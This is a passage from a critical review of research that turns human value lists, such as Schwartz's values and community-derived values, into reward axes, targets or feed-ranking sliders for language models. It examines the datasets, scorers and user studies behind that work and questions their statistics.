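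In *MAP*, users set a minimum level for each value instead of a weight. The program then looks for the model that reaches every level while staying as close as possible to the original, and calculates the weights that would produce it. It can also find that no such model exists. For example, OPT-1.3B could not reach the 80th percentile of its earlier scores on humour, helpfulness and harmlessness together, although a larger Llama 2 model could.

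Levels seem easier to choose than weights. When the researchers fine-tuned models with randomly chosen weights, 35 per cent improved on both helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 52 per cent when the weights were calculated from achievable levels. A user who sets weights with sliders, without this calculation, could easily make a system worse on a value they meant to raise.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a weighted sum can reach every combination of average scores that no other combination beats. The proof is about averages, so it is consistent with the earlier example, in which no weights could satisfy a passenger who wanted the most comfortable ride with a safety score of at least 0.8. A car that takes the fast ride half the time and the slow ride the other half averages 0.85 for safety and 0.65 for comfort, which beats the moderate ride's 0.85 and 0.6, but half of its rides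 still fall below the passenger's minimum. A good average is therefore not enough for a value that people treat as a limit on every act, as many treat sanctity.

### FULCRA's ten values

Yao and colleagues labelled the FULCRA dataset with Schwartz's values, intending it as a foundation for training. They took 2,500 questions designed to provoke harmful replies and two language-model answers to each. They had GPT-4 label every answer under five different prompts and used the majority label. When the five runs disagreed too much, three annotators with master's degrees in psychology decided. GPT-4 was consistent across prompts on most labels, and no person corrected those.

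As a check, the three annotators and GPT-4 each labelled 200 answers from scratch. GPT-4's labels from different prompts agreed with one another about as well as the annotators' labels did, at around 0.72 for the ten values. The annotators agreed with each other much more when they revised GPT-4's labels. Yao and colleagues take this as evidence that the labels are valid, but anchoring could explain the higher agreement just as well, since people who start from the same suggestion tend to end up near it.

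One example from the dataset shows how much the grounding matters. When asked how much hitmen cost, one model replied that hiring one is illegal and received positive labels for conformity, security and benevolence. Another model listed prices and was labelled −1 for conformity, −1 for security and +1 for achievement, apparently because it completed the task. That hardly fits what Schwartz meant by achievement. A user who raised the weight on achievement to get an ambitious career adviser would be rewarding the model for answering such questions.

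### When a rare value looks easy to score

Yao and colleagues then trained five language models to predict the labels, so that one could later supply rewards. Llama2-7B did best overall.

| Value | Accuracy of Llama2-7B | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 96.3% | 94.2–96.3% |
| Stimulation | 94.4% | 93.5–95.2% |
| Hedonism | 93.5% | 93.5–94.4% |
| Power | 90.7% | 87.2–90.7% |
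| Universalism | 89.8% | 82.8–89.8% |
| Achievement | 78.9% | 68.0–78.9% |
| Conformity | 76.7% | 65.2–76.7% |
| Self-direction | 76.5% | 60.7–76.5% |
| Security | 71.6% | 58.3–71.6% |
| Benevolence | 63.0% | 54.9–68.6% |

Tradition appears to be easier to recognise than any other value, and benevolence harder, but this is probably because tradition seldom comes up in answers to questions about crime and abuse. If it mattered in 30 of the 500 test answers, for example, a scorer that always outputs 0 would be right 94 per cent of the time without ever detecting it. A scorer that found 20 of the 30 cases and raised eight false alarms would be 96.4 per cent accurate, despite missing a third of the cases.

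The range across models supports this reading. The best and worst models differ by more than 13 points on benevolence and security, which suggests that skill matters there. The gap is at most about two points on tradition, stimulation and hedonism, as one would expect if nearly all the accuracy came from answering 0. Yao and colleagues note that hedonism and stimulation get comparatively little attention in the data. To know how well the scorer handles tradition, a developer would need to see how many of the relevant answers it catches.

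Benevolence is common in the data, so a scorer can't do well by ignoring it, and Llama2-7B gets it wrong more than a third of the time. A developer who trains on these axes therefore relies on scorers that make many errors on common values and may have learned very little about rare ones. Schwartz's list was supposed to cover more than safety risks, but a scorer can't learn to recognise motives that hardly appear in its data. The remedy is to collect questions about weddings, careers, holidays and religion as well as crimes such as contract killing.

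### Recognised in all cultures?

Yao and colleagues cite Schwartz for the claim that people across all cultures recognise the ten values. This is roughly right but too strong, since Schwartz's surveys covered little of Africa and didn't always separate all ten values.

FULCRA relies on a different claim, that people in different cultures would give the same label to the same answer. The surveys can't support this, and neither can the dataset, because its labels came from GPT-4 and three psychology graduates. The argument that ten basic values adapt better than a list of risks depends on this untested claim.

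### Aiming at a target instead of maximising

The 2023 version of FULCRA proposed an alignment method and left the experiments for later. A model would get a target for each of the ten values, and training would bring its answers as close to the targets as possible. Yao and colleagues suggest taking the targets from experts, from national data such as the European Social Survey, or from a person's own questionnaire. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, give a formula for the distance that training should minimise:

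distance = |t₁ − v₁| + |t₂ − v₂| + … + |tₖ − vₖ|

Here tᵢ is the target for value i and vᵢ is the score of the model's answer on that value. This differs from a weighted sum, in which a positive weight always makes a higher score better. The table shows the distance on tradition alone when the scorer uses FULCRA's three labels.

| Target for tradition | Answer opposes it (−1) | Answer is unrelated (0) | Answer supports it (+1) |
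|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

A community with a target of 0.4 has asked for four times as much tradition as one with a target of 0.1, yet for both the best answer neither supports nor attacks tradition. The best answer supports tradition only when the target is above 0.5. Someone who has no preference and sets the target to zero would get a system that avoids the subject, because answers that support tradition and answers that attack it are equally far from zero.

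The cut-off at 0.5 is more of a problem when targets come from survey data. Suppose a developer converts a six-point importance scale into targets from −1 to 1. An average of 4.5 becomes 0.4 and an average of 5.0 becomes 0.6, so a half-point difference determines whether the system seeks or avoids tradition. A translation that makes tradition sound more appealing could produce that difference.

A scorer that gives fractions would soften these effects. Targets have an advantage over weights because they can represent a person who wants some deference from an assistant but not as much as possible. Designers could also weight the distance from each target, so that missing the target on tradition is penalized more for some users than for others.

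### Two lists on the same task

Yao and colleagues ran the alignment experiments for a later version of their paper in 2024. Ye and colleagues reused the method to compare Schwartz's ten values with a list of their own. Theirs is the only one of these projects to try two value lists on the same training task.

They built their list by having language models extract values from a large body of chatbot text, measuring 33 models under 21 prompts, and using principal components analysis to reduce the results to five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. To set the targets for each list, they used a dataset in which people had chosen between two replies, and looked for the scores closest to those of the chosen replies and furthest from those of the rejected ones. They then trained a model towards each set of targets and measured how harmless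 and helpful it became.

| Value list | Scorer | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's ten (2024 result) | Built for Schwartz's values | −1.52 | 2.15 |
| Schwartz's ten | Works with any list | −1.40 | 2.13 |
| The five new factors | Works with any list | −1.26 | 2.16 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that their list is better. They confusingly call −1.26 the "lowest" harmlessness, but their conclusion makes sense only if higher numbers are better. On that reading, the new list scores 0.14 and 0.03 higher. They report no margins of error. The two results for Schwartz's values, which come from different scorers, differ by 0.12 and 0.02, so changing the scorer seems to matter about as much as changing the list.

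The lists also differ in length, which makes it harder to attribute any improvement to the new factors themselves. In a separate test, Ye and colleagues used models' value scores to predict which of two models was safer. Predictions were correct 74 per cent of the time with Schwartz's ten values, 81 per cent with his four higher-order groups and 87 per cent with the five factors, with margins of 9 to 16 points. Reducing Schwartz's ten axes to four improved accuracy about as much as then switching to the five factors.

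The comparison also favoured the new factors because Ye and colleagues derived them from the behaviour of language models and then tested how well they described that behaviour. On the half of the data held back for this test, the five factors reached a comparative fit index of 0.68, against 0.56 for Schwartz's four groups and 0.23 for his ten values. All three are far below the usual minimum of 0.90 for questionnaires. The poor fit of Schwartz's theory to language models is not evidence against it as a theory of people.

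More importantly, the experiment scored both lists on helpfulness and harmlessness. A list could score well on these and still leave out filial piety, or anything else a particular community wants. The experiment was also entirely in English and used one target for everybody.

Adams and colleagues also used two lists of attributes, but they used different questions for each, so their results don't show how the lists compare. One list had six moral foundations, including liberty, and its questions came from the Moral Integrity Corpus. The other covered helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Their system involves no training. A language model reads an attribute's definition and five similar examples, then scores the available answers to a question. The system picks the answer whose scores are nearest to the user's target.

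Over all possible moral targets, the system chose the right answer 55 to 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing between two answers. Increasing the model's size from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters raised accuracy on a sample of targets from 59.0 to 68.4 per cent for the helpfulness list, but only from 58.1 to 58.9 per cent for the moral foundations.

The labels may be the obstacle. In one case, an answer recommended breaking up amicably with a partner. All three workers' rules of thumb involved care, but one also involved loyalty and another liberty, so the answer scores 1.0 for care and 0.67 each for loyalty and liberty. These scores depend on which rules the workers happened to think of, so even someone who understood the theory perfectly couldn't predict them reliably. If two workers disagree outright about an answer, their marks cancel, and it can score 0.5,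 the same as an answer unrelated to the foundation.

A fair comparison of two taxonomies would use the same base model, the same kind of scorer, the same amount of training and, if possible, the same number of axes. People from several communities would set weights on both lists, then choose between the resulting replies without knowing which list was used for each. None of these projects has made such a comparison, so there is not yet experimental evidence that Schwartz's values make better reward axes than the moral foundations, or that either works better than a list a team writes itself.

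### Whose ratings train the model

Projects that choose axes from outside psychology still face the problem of grounding them. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, used five axes of their own: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a language model's replies to prompts about gender. Although everyone first received a definition of each axis, people who rated the same reply on the same axis gave different ratings in 85.3 per cent of cases.

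Part of the disagreement was between demographic groups. Men rated the replies 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44 per cent higher for emotional awareness than White participants did. The axes were also less distinct than their names suggest, since people rated about a fifth of the emotionally aware replies as toxic.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven models on ratings from different groups, using only toxicity and emotional awareness. Models trained on feedback from liberal, White and female participants improved by 5.0, 4.7 and 3.4 percentage points more than models trained on feedback from conservative, Black and male participants, respectively. Any measure of improvement depends on a standard for what counts as toxic or emotionally aware, and these groups apply different standards, so the results don't show that some groups give better feedback.

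How the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than training on majority votes. Some of this difference may come from the amount of data, because each axis had 5,475 ratings but only 1,761 replies, so majority voting leaves at most a third as many examples. Still, the result gives developers a practical reason, besides fairness, to keep the minority readings that ValueNet's filter removed.

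Training a separate model for each group only partly solves the problem, because agreement on toxicity within each group was low (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44). A model trained on conservatives' ratings will still misjudge what many conservatives find toxic, and only the individual user can identify those errors.

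## Experiments in which users set the weights

Researchers mostly chose the weights or targets in the training experiments, but Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let users set the weights. Their tool re-sorts a person's Twitter/X feed by nineteen of Schwartz's values, and they tested it in two experiments with 141 and 250 participants.

### One ranking by hand

GPT-4o scores each post on all nineteen values in a single prompt, using the post's text, any images and the descriptions of links. Suppose it has scored three posts that appear in both Maya's and Leo's feeds. Maya sets tradition to 1, caring to 0.5 and achievement to −0.5. Leo sets tradition to −0.5, caring to 0.5 and achievement to 1. Both leave the other sliders at 0.

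| Post | Tradition | Caring | Achievement | Maya's total | Leo's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A grandmother's recipe for a religious holiday | 5 | 2 | 0 | 6 | −1.5 |
| A promotion after years of night school | 0 | 1 | 6 | −2.5 | 6.5 |
| A request for help with a sick neighbour's shopping | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

For example, Maya's total for the recipe is 1 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 0 = 6. She sees the recipe first, then the neighbour, then the promotion. Leo sees them in the opposite order.

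No post can score below 0, so a negative weight only pushes down posts that support a value. Leo's feed shows fewer holiday recipes, but it doesn't promote posts that criticise tradition. When two posts tie, the tool keeps them in Twitter's original order. Ties are common if a user moves only one slider, because most posts score 0 on any given value.

### Checking GPT-4o's scores against people's

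To check the scorer, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used about 4,500 posts that Epstein and colleagues had asked people to rate, each with at least four raters. GPT-4o's scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while a single person's ratings differed from the average of the other raters by 1.07. GPT-4o also did better than a single person on a measure that penalises large errors more heavily.

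Agreement with an average can hide disagreement between people. Suppose three people give a post 6 for respect and three give it 0. A scorer that outputs 3 matches the average exactly, while each person is 3.6 points from the average of the other five. By this measure, the scorer looks far better than any human, although its score is three points away from every rater's.

A scorer can also do well on this measure while missing rare values. Epstein and colleagues report average human ratings separately for posts that a first pass had flagged for a value and for all other posts. For interpersonal conformity, which the feed tool calls "respect", the averages were 0.79 and 0.63. A scorer that always output 0 would therefore have passed the test for respect, with an error between 0.63 and 0.79 points, compared with 0.90 for GPT-4o and 0.94 for a single person. It would also have passed for dominance,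 with an error between 0.37 and 0.47, compared with 0.60 for GPT-4o. These averages come from a slightly larger set of posts than the test used.

Epstein and colleagues' less favourable result for GPT-4o comes from a different measure, which compares how two raters rank the nineteen values within a post. The average correlation was 0.201 between two people and 0.165 between GPT-4o and a person. That version of GPT-4o had no worked examples in its prompt, whereas the feed tool's version has two. Epstein and colleagues caution that this measure understates agreement, because most ratings are 0 and small differences can change the ranking a lot. GPT-4o does better than a single person on one measure and worse on the other, but neither directly tests the feed tool's task, which is to order different posts correctly on the same value.

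### Can people recognise a feed ranked by one value?

Study 1 tested whether users could see the effect of a value in their own feeds. It worked like this:

1. Participants installed a browser extension that collected posts from their "For You" feed, which Twitter ranks mainly by predicted engagement, such as likes and replies.
2. They completed the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, which identified their most important values.
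3. The tool took about 270 posts and ranked them by one of those values, with a weight of 1 on it and 0 on everything else.
4. Participants saw the top twenty posts from this ranking next to the top twenty from Twitter's ranking, without labels, and chose the feed with more content reflecting the value.
5. They did this four times, with a different value and new posts each time.

Participants chose the value-ranked feed in 76.1 per cent of trials, a rate the researchers call recognisability. Guessing would give 50 per cent. If participants guessed whenever they couldn't tell the feeds apart, they could tell them apart in about 52 per cent of trials.

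Recognisability varied a lot between values.

| Value | Trials | Recognised | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 4 | 100% | 100–100% |
| Preservation of nature | 10 | 90.0% | 60–100% |
| Caring | 39 | 89.7% | 79–97% |
| Universal concern | 55 | 89.1% | 82–96% |
| Tradition | 17 | 82.4% | 65–100% |
| Self-directed thoughts | 84 | 72.6% | 63–81% |
| Stimulation | 18 | 66.7% | 44–89% |
| Self-directed actions | 71 | 62.0% | 51–73% |
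| Interpersonal conformity | 17 | 47.1% | 24–71% |

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues write that preservation of nature reached 100 per cent, but their table lists 90. The 100 per cent for dominance rests on four trials. Its interval is misleading because the researchers calculated it by resampling their results, and resampling four successes always gives four successes.

The samples are small because each participant saw only values they held strongly, and few people rank dominance or nature near the top. Study 1 therefore can't show whether people would recognise a value they care little about, which matters for anyone who wants to lower the weight of such a value.

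Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that a figure can be low because the value is harder to explain or because Twitter's ranking already favours it. Stimulation and hedonism were the two strongest values in the ordinary feeds collected in Study 2, so ranking by stimulation may not change a feed much. Interpersonal conformity has the further problem that people often show tact by not posting something, which neither GPT-4o nor a reader can see.

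Recognisability is a useful measure because it uses each person's own idea of a value. If GPT-4o's scores for tradition didn't match a user's idea of it at all, the user would have trouble picking out the tradition feed. But recognisability is better at revealing wrong posts than missing ones. A Hindu user might see a feed full of Christmas posts and correctly identify it as the tradition feed, without knowing that the scorer had given posts about Diwali a 0.

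### More sliders

In Study 2, participants set the weights themselves. Everyone saw all nineteen sliders, but the researchers randomly assigned how many each person could move: one, two, three, four, five or all nineteen. Participants adjusted the sliders while watching their feed change. Then, in four rounds with new posts, they tried to pick out the feed that used their settings.

| Test | Recognised | Trials in which people could tell, if the rest were guesses |
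|---|---|---|
| Study 1: one value, weight of 1 | 76.1% | 52% |
| Study 2: moved one slider | 72.6% | 45% |
| Study 2: moved more than one slider | 61.5% | 23% |

Moving a second slider roughly halved the share of trials in which people could tell the feeds apart. Adding more sliders made little further difference, and people who could move all nineteen still recognised their feeds 61.0 per cent of the time. The overall trend across the number of sliders was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), but the difference between one slider and several was (p = 0.02). The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, though an earlier pilot with 150 people had shown the same drop and plateau.

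Jahanbakhsh and colleagues think the drop probably happens because people have to keep several concepts in mind. The feeds may also contribute. Twenty posts chosen for caring, achievement and novelty contain less of each value than twenty chosen for that value alone, so there is less to notice. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but a designer could try to by asking people about one value at a time in a feed shaped by several.

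Participants might also have succeeded by spotting their usual Twitter feed and choosing the other one. A smaller test with 69 people addressed this by replacing the Twitter feed with a random shuffle of the same posts. Recognisability was 71.1 per cent with one slider and 69.4 per cent with nineteen, so people could detect the values without a familiar feed to rule out. The nineteen-slider figure was higher than in the test against Twitter's feed, which suggests that Twitter's feed is a harder comparison than a random one, perhaps because it already reflects some of what users value.

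The sliders didn't seem to tire people. Participants with one slider reported the least effort, but the differences between groups were not significant. Some participants limited to two or five values complained about the limit, while some with all nineteen said there were too many. These experiments therefore don't establish a maximum number of axes, but they do suggest that people can move many sliders without much effort and still have a poor idea of what effect the sliders had. Starting with one or two sliders and letting users add more would at least show them a clear effect first.

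### What people did with the sliders

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues looked more closely at the 47 participants who could move every slider. They don't list the average weight on each value, but they do compare each person's slider settings with their scores on a questionnaire about personal values. The correlation was positive for 93.6 per cent of participants and averaged 0.39. Participants completed the questionnaire just before they used the sliders, which may have encouraged them to be consistent. Even so, a correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15 per cent of the variation in the settings, so a developer who set someone's weights from a values questionnaire would often get them wrong.

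Interviews with thirteen other people, recruited through university mailing lists, help explain why. Many used the sliders to find topics. One raised "achievement" to get posts about AI, and another raised "responsibility" and "equality" to find research on fairness in computer science. A third cared about nature but lowered its slider because she expected Twitter's discussions of it to bring out the worst in people. Anyone who read her weights as her values would wrongly conclude that she was indifferent or hostile to nature.

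The weights users choose also depend on which other values are available. In a related experiment, *Alexandria* (2025), users offered a single value system gave "equality" an average weight of 0.50, while users offered 78 values gave it an average of 0.07.

The researchers also tested whether people's weights followed Schwartz's circle, with neighbouring values moving together and opposite ones apart. They report a correlation of −0.15 between two values' distance on the circle and the product of their weights, and conclude that the weights follow it. However, their distance formula gives its largest results for neighbouring values, which would make a negative correlation evidence against the circle. The formula may be misprinted. Either way, the relationship is weak, so sliders linked according to the circle would have overridden many of these people's choices.

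### How far the feeds moved

The new feeds were very different from Twitter's. To compare two rankings of the same posts, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.06 across 188 feeds from the 47 participants, so, ignoring ties, the two rankings put about 53 per cent of pairs in the same order. Individual feeds ranged from −0.57 to 0.67.

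Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current ranking algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. The low tau shows that the sliders reordered the feed a lot, but it doesn't establish this conclusion on its own, because a random shuffle would also give a value near 0. The evidence that the reordering was related to values comes from the recognition tests. The experiments didn't test whether people would choose the new feeds over Twitter's for everyday use. All the posts came from the "For You" feed, so Twitter's algorithm had already selected the posts that the sliders could rearrange.

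The researchers also added up GPT-4o's scores in each feed, giving more weight to posts near the top. The totals rose for all four of Schwartz's broad groups of values, on average by 4.47 points for self-transcendence, 3.83 for openness to change, 1.31 for conservation and 1.27 for self-enhancement, out of a possible 42.4. People seem to have moved their feeds towards concern for others and new ideas. But many posts express several values, so the total for a value can rise even if nobody moved its slider.

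### New names for old values

The researchers chose the sliders' simpler names in consultation with a cultural psychologist, and they also shortened several definitions.

| Schwartz's name and meaning | Name on the slider | Definition shown to users |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance: power through control over people | Power | Influence and the right to command |
| Hedonism: pleasure and gratification of the senses | Pleasure | Hedonism |
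| Humility: recognising one's insignificance in the larger scheme | Humility | Being humble |
| Dependability: being a reliable member of one's own group | Responsibility | Being responsible and loyal to others |
| Universal concern: equality, justice and protection for everyone | Equality | Commitment to equality, justice and protection for all |

Some of these changes are harmless. "Pleasure" is clearer than "hedonism", though its definition doesn't help. Others shift the meaning. In Schwartz's classic list, "power" includes control over both money and people, but on the sliders it covers only people, and "wealth" is separate. Dependability is about one's own group, while someone can be responsible without belonging to any group.

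In the largest shift, the self-enhancement group, which contains achievement, dominance, resources and face, became "personal growth". Most people would take personal growth to mean learning and developing, but a user who looked under that name would find sliders for power, wealth and reputation. The fuller definitions that Epstein and colleagues gave to GPT-4o put "learning things for oneself" and improving one's abilities under self-directed thoughts, which is in a different group, openness to change. Schwartz and colleagues also use "growth" as a technical term for motivations that contrast with self-protection.

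The evidence for Schwartz's values comes from questionnaires with fixed wording. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* collects the authorised translations of his four instruments, so that researchers can use the same items. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* presents a shorter, carefully reworded version of the European Social Survey's values scale and warns that its scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. Its developers expect the relative importance of the values to stay much the same, but say they can't verify this until they have collected data. A slider with a new name and a six-word definition differs much more from the original questionnaire than their revision does.

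The recognition tests can't show whether the renamed values kept Schwartz's meanings, because the researchers gave GPT-4o the new names and definitions too. If GPT-4o and a user both interpret "respect" in its everyday sense, the user will recognise the respect feed, even though that sense differs from Schwartz's interpersonal conformity. The feed may still suit the user, but it would be sorting by a value that the cross-cultural research did not study, so the developer could no longer cite that research to support it.

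A developer could test the slider names by showing people the questionnaire's portraits and asking which slider each belongs to. If most people put the portrait of someone who wants to tell others what to do under "power", that name works. If they put the portraits about learning under "personal growth", that name should change.

### Only Americans

Both studies recruited only people living in the United States, as did the study that supplied the human ratings used to check GPT-4o. Participants in Study 2 had a median age of 34, and just over half were Democrats. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge they can't predict how the method would affect people elsewhere, even though they chose Schwartz's values partly for their universality.

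The results therefore don't show whether a user in Ghana would recognise a tradition feed, or whether "respect" would suggest the same conduct in Turkish. They also don't show how well the tool serves minorities within the United States, because the researchers didn't report recognisability by ethnic or religious group. But the method would be easy to use elsewhere, since participants bring their own posts and judge them by their own standards. If tradition feeds were recognisable to 80 per cent of Americans but only 55 per cent of Ghanaians, the developer would know that the axis, its translation or the available posts needed work.

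### Weights that a community sets together

In all these experiments, each person set weights for their own feed. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues say that communities could also use the method, for example on Mastodon, a social network made up of independently run servers. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes feeds that communities design around shared values, and a daily ballot on what a feed should prioritise. There appears to be no published experiment in which a community jointly set the weights on a list of named values, although a small or recent one could easily have been missed.

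Joint weights raise problems that individual sliders don't. Suppose Maya and Leo share a feed and average their settings, which gives 0.25 for tradition, 0.5 for caring and 0.25 for achievement. The post about the sick neighbour comes first with 3 points, followed by the recipe with 2.25 and the promotion with 2. This is a reasonable compromise, since both had ranked the post about the neighbour second.

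But Leo can do better by exaggerating. If he sets tradition and caring to −1 and leaves achievement at 1, the averages become 0, −0.25 and 0.25. The promotion now wins with 1.25 points, and the neighbour drops to last with −1.5. Using the median setting for each value would make this tactic less effective in a larger group. Experiments would still have to test whether people vote honestly, whether they recognise the resulting feed, and whether those who lose the vote would keep using it.

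## Axes gathered from communities or from data

A community that votes on how to weight Schwartz's nineteen values still has to accept those nineteen values. Several projects instead build the list of values from what people have written about an issue, what they say in interviews or which replies they choose.

### Values drawn from opinions on one issue

*Axies* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for finding the values that matter in a particular context. Six annotators tried it on Covid-19 measures and sustainable energy.

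The opinions came from Dutch surveys in the spring of 2020, in which citizens chose between policies and could explain why. There were 59,461 opinions about lifting Covid restrictions and 3,221 about renewable energy in one municipality. Nobody could read them all, so software chose which ones to show:

1. A language model turns each opinion into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning.
2. An annotator reads an opinion, thinks about which value lies behind it, and adds that value to a personal list or revises an earlier entry.
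3. The software shows the annotator the opinion that differs most from those the group has already seen and from the values on the annotator's list.
4. The annotator stops when several new opinions in a row have changed nothing.
5. Three annotators meet to combine their lists. The software shows them the two most similar values, and they merge the pair, reword it or keep both, then move on to the next pair.

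Step 3 is designed to find unusual opinions, so annotators are more likely to notice a concern that only a few people mention. The Finnish survey's cut-off of 50 mentions had the opposite effect.

Each annotator read for a little over an hour, and each group then spent nearly two hours combining its lists. One list therefore took about nine hours of work, not counting the surveys, far less than the decades of work on Schwartz's questionnaires.

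The same researchers later compared their lists with Schwartz's ten values. Two graduate students with a background in policy making rated how much it would help a policy maker to know citizens' preferences on each value. They rated the Covid values more useful than Schwartz's for Covid policy, and the energy values more useful than Schwartz's for energy policy. Laypeople, 72 online workers, found Schwartz's values as clear as the Covid values and clearer than the energy values. But when they labelled opinions, they used the Covid and energy values more often than Schwartz's and agreed more with one another about where they applied, although agreement was low for every list.

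For a reward axis, agreement in labelling matters more than how clear a value seems. People can find "self-direction" clear and still disagree about whether a complaint about wind turbines expresses it. The local lists led to better agreement, at least for these two issues.

Two groups worked on each issue separately, so comparing their lists gives some idea of how much a list depends on who makes it. Every value in one group's list had a counterpart in the other's, but two values counted as counterparts if they had just one opinion in common. For energy, one group listed "fairness", while the other split roughly the same concern into "equal opportunities" and "regional benefits", so citizens would have had one slider or two depending on the group. All six annotators were researchers in their twenties or thirties who studied values and lived in the Netherlands, so groups of farmers or nurses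 might have differed more.

The energy lists also included "distrust", the view that government and large companies should not be in charge of solving citizens' problems. The online workers found it the least clear of the local values. Still, planners would want to know about it, and Schwartz's list has no obvious place for it.

### Two lists for one history tutor

Annotators in that method interpret other people's opinions. In *CALMA* (Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), participants derived the axes themselves, for a chatbot that teaches history to high-school students. One group was 11 MIT students, all US citizens, and the other was 15 professionals from India. Participants talked to a language model about history, labelled the qualities they noticed in its answers and grouped the labels. Each group then met to agree on a list, and the researchers compared the two lists.

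| MIT students | Indian professionals |
|---|---|
| Cultural context | Inclusive |
| Source | Fact/power |
| Empathy | Emotion |
| Comprehension level | Complexity |
| Localisation/geographic breadth | Specificity |
| Confidence level | Misleading |
| (no counterpart) | Prescriptive |
| (no counterpart) | Schools of thought |
| (no counterpart) | Completeness |
| (no counterpart) | Citation |
| (no counterpart) | Wrong premise |

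Some of these pairs are similar, such as empathy and emotion, but geographic breadth and specificity have little in common. Hardly any of the axes resemble Schwartz's values, because the participants were describing what makes a good history answer, not what they value in life. A developer who had given this tutor sliders for tradition and security would have missed most of what both groups asked for.

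Both groups also labelled answers as biased, but the Indian group mainly meant religious and colonial bias, and the MIT group mainly meant race and cultural framing. Building the list locally solves this problem only if participants also write the definitions and supply examples, as they did here.

Twelve Indian participants met online and lost time to technical problems, while six MIT students met in person and had longer to discuss definitions. Given these differences, the longer Indian list doesn't show that the Indian participants cared about more things. The Indian definitions of "specificity" and "completeness" both require an answer to cover all key aspects, so giving every axis equal weight would count thoroughness twice.

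Two of the Indian axes would not work in a weighted sum as they stand. "Complexity" should suit the pupil, so it needs a target rather than a positive weight. "Schools of thought" lets a teacher choose which interpretation of history an answer follows, and interpretations can't be ranked from less to more. People won't always describe what matters to them as quantities that a system can maximise.

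The pilot by Soni and colleagues shows that people without special expertise can produce usable axes. The researchers did not sample either group to be representative. They also did not train a tutor on the lists, so the pilot does not show that students would learn more from one.

### Interviews and the moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) replaced the human interviewer with a chatbot based on GPT-4, which let them interview 500 people, a sample representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. OpenAI funded the first run, according to *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the results.

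Participants picked one of three difficult messages and considered how an assistant should reply. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. If participants answered with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", a chatbot asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to. It then wrote a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. Participants could edit the card, and 97 per cent ended up with one.

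A card is much more specific than the label on a slider. "Honesty", for example, can become one card about matching claims to the strength of the evidence, another about how a listener might misinterpret one's words, and a third about whether the words feel true to oneself. Each card already includes part of its grounding.

To rank the cards, the researchers had GPT-4 write stories about people who moved from one value to another, and asked participants whether the person in each story had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second for that context. These arrows form a moral graph. The PageRank algorithm then scored the values, giving more credit to arrows from highly ranked values.

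The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Participants took a median of 15 minutes, and each used about 35,000 tokens (the units of text a language model processes), for a total of about 17.5 million. When participants saw where their value had ended up, 89 per cent thought its position was fair.

PageRank may also raise the ranking of values held by a minority with relevant experience. Women who had considered an abortion named "informed autonomy" more often than any other value. It rose to the top of the PageRank results as more people took part, but fell slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes. This example is encouraging, but it covers only one value on one question.

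The moral graph identifies the wisest value for each context without anyone setting weights. A developer could still turn a card into an axis by having a language model rate how well a reply fits it. However, the arrows record what a majority considers wiser, whereas adjustable weights are for people who still disagree. The stories may create some of the agreement, because GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could influence the result. One check would be to give other participants a story in which the person moves in the opposite direction.

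Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether values gathered for one question apply to others. Participants endorsed 38.2 per cent of the cards written for their own question and 38.3 per cent of those written for a different one. They conclude that the values generalise. But the cards may be so broad that they suit almost any question, which would undermine the claim that they are specific. Participants also saw cards that resembled their own, which made them more likely to endorse cards from other questions.

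### Large inventories and who wrote them

In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tried to collect as many values as possible and built a dataset of about 218,000 values, rights and duties. The feed tool's designers cited this catalogue as a reason to prefer a short list. Even without repeats, it has about 4,200 values, 4,600 rights and 12,800 duties, which is far too many for sliders.

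The researchers had GPT-4 write all the entries by listing the values, rights and duties that bear on each of 31,000 situations, which people had typed into an online demonstration of another AI system. Three people checked a sample of the entries and unanimously approved 91 per cent of it. The entries include 40 of the 41 rights that the researchers counted in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

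The people who checked the entries could add missing ones, but did so only 0.35 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence that the entries were complete, because someone who has just read a fluent list of considerations may not think hard about what it omits. Sorensen and colleagues also recruited 613 annotators from varied backgrounds, all living in the United States, and found no significant differences between groups in how much they agreed with the entries. The researchers warn that GPT-4 may have reproduced the values of majority groups.

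They used the dataset to train a smaller model, Kaleido, which picks out the values that bear on an action and can combine them into one judgement:

judgement = r₁d₁ + r₂d₂ + … + rₖdₖ

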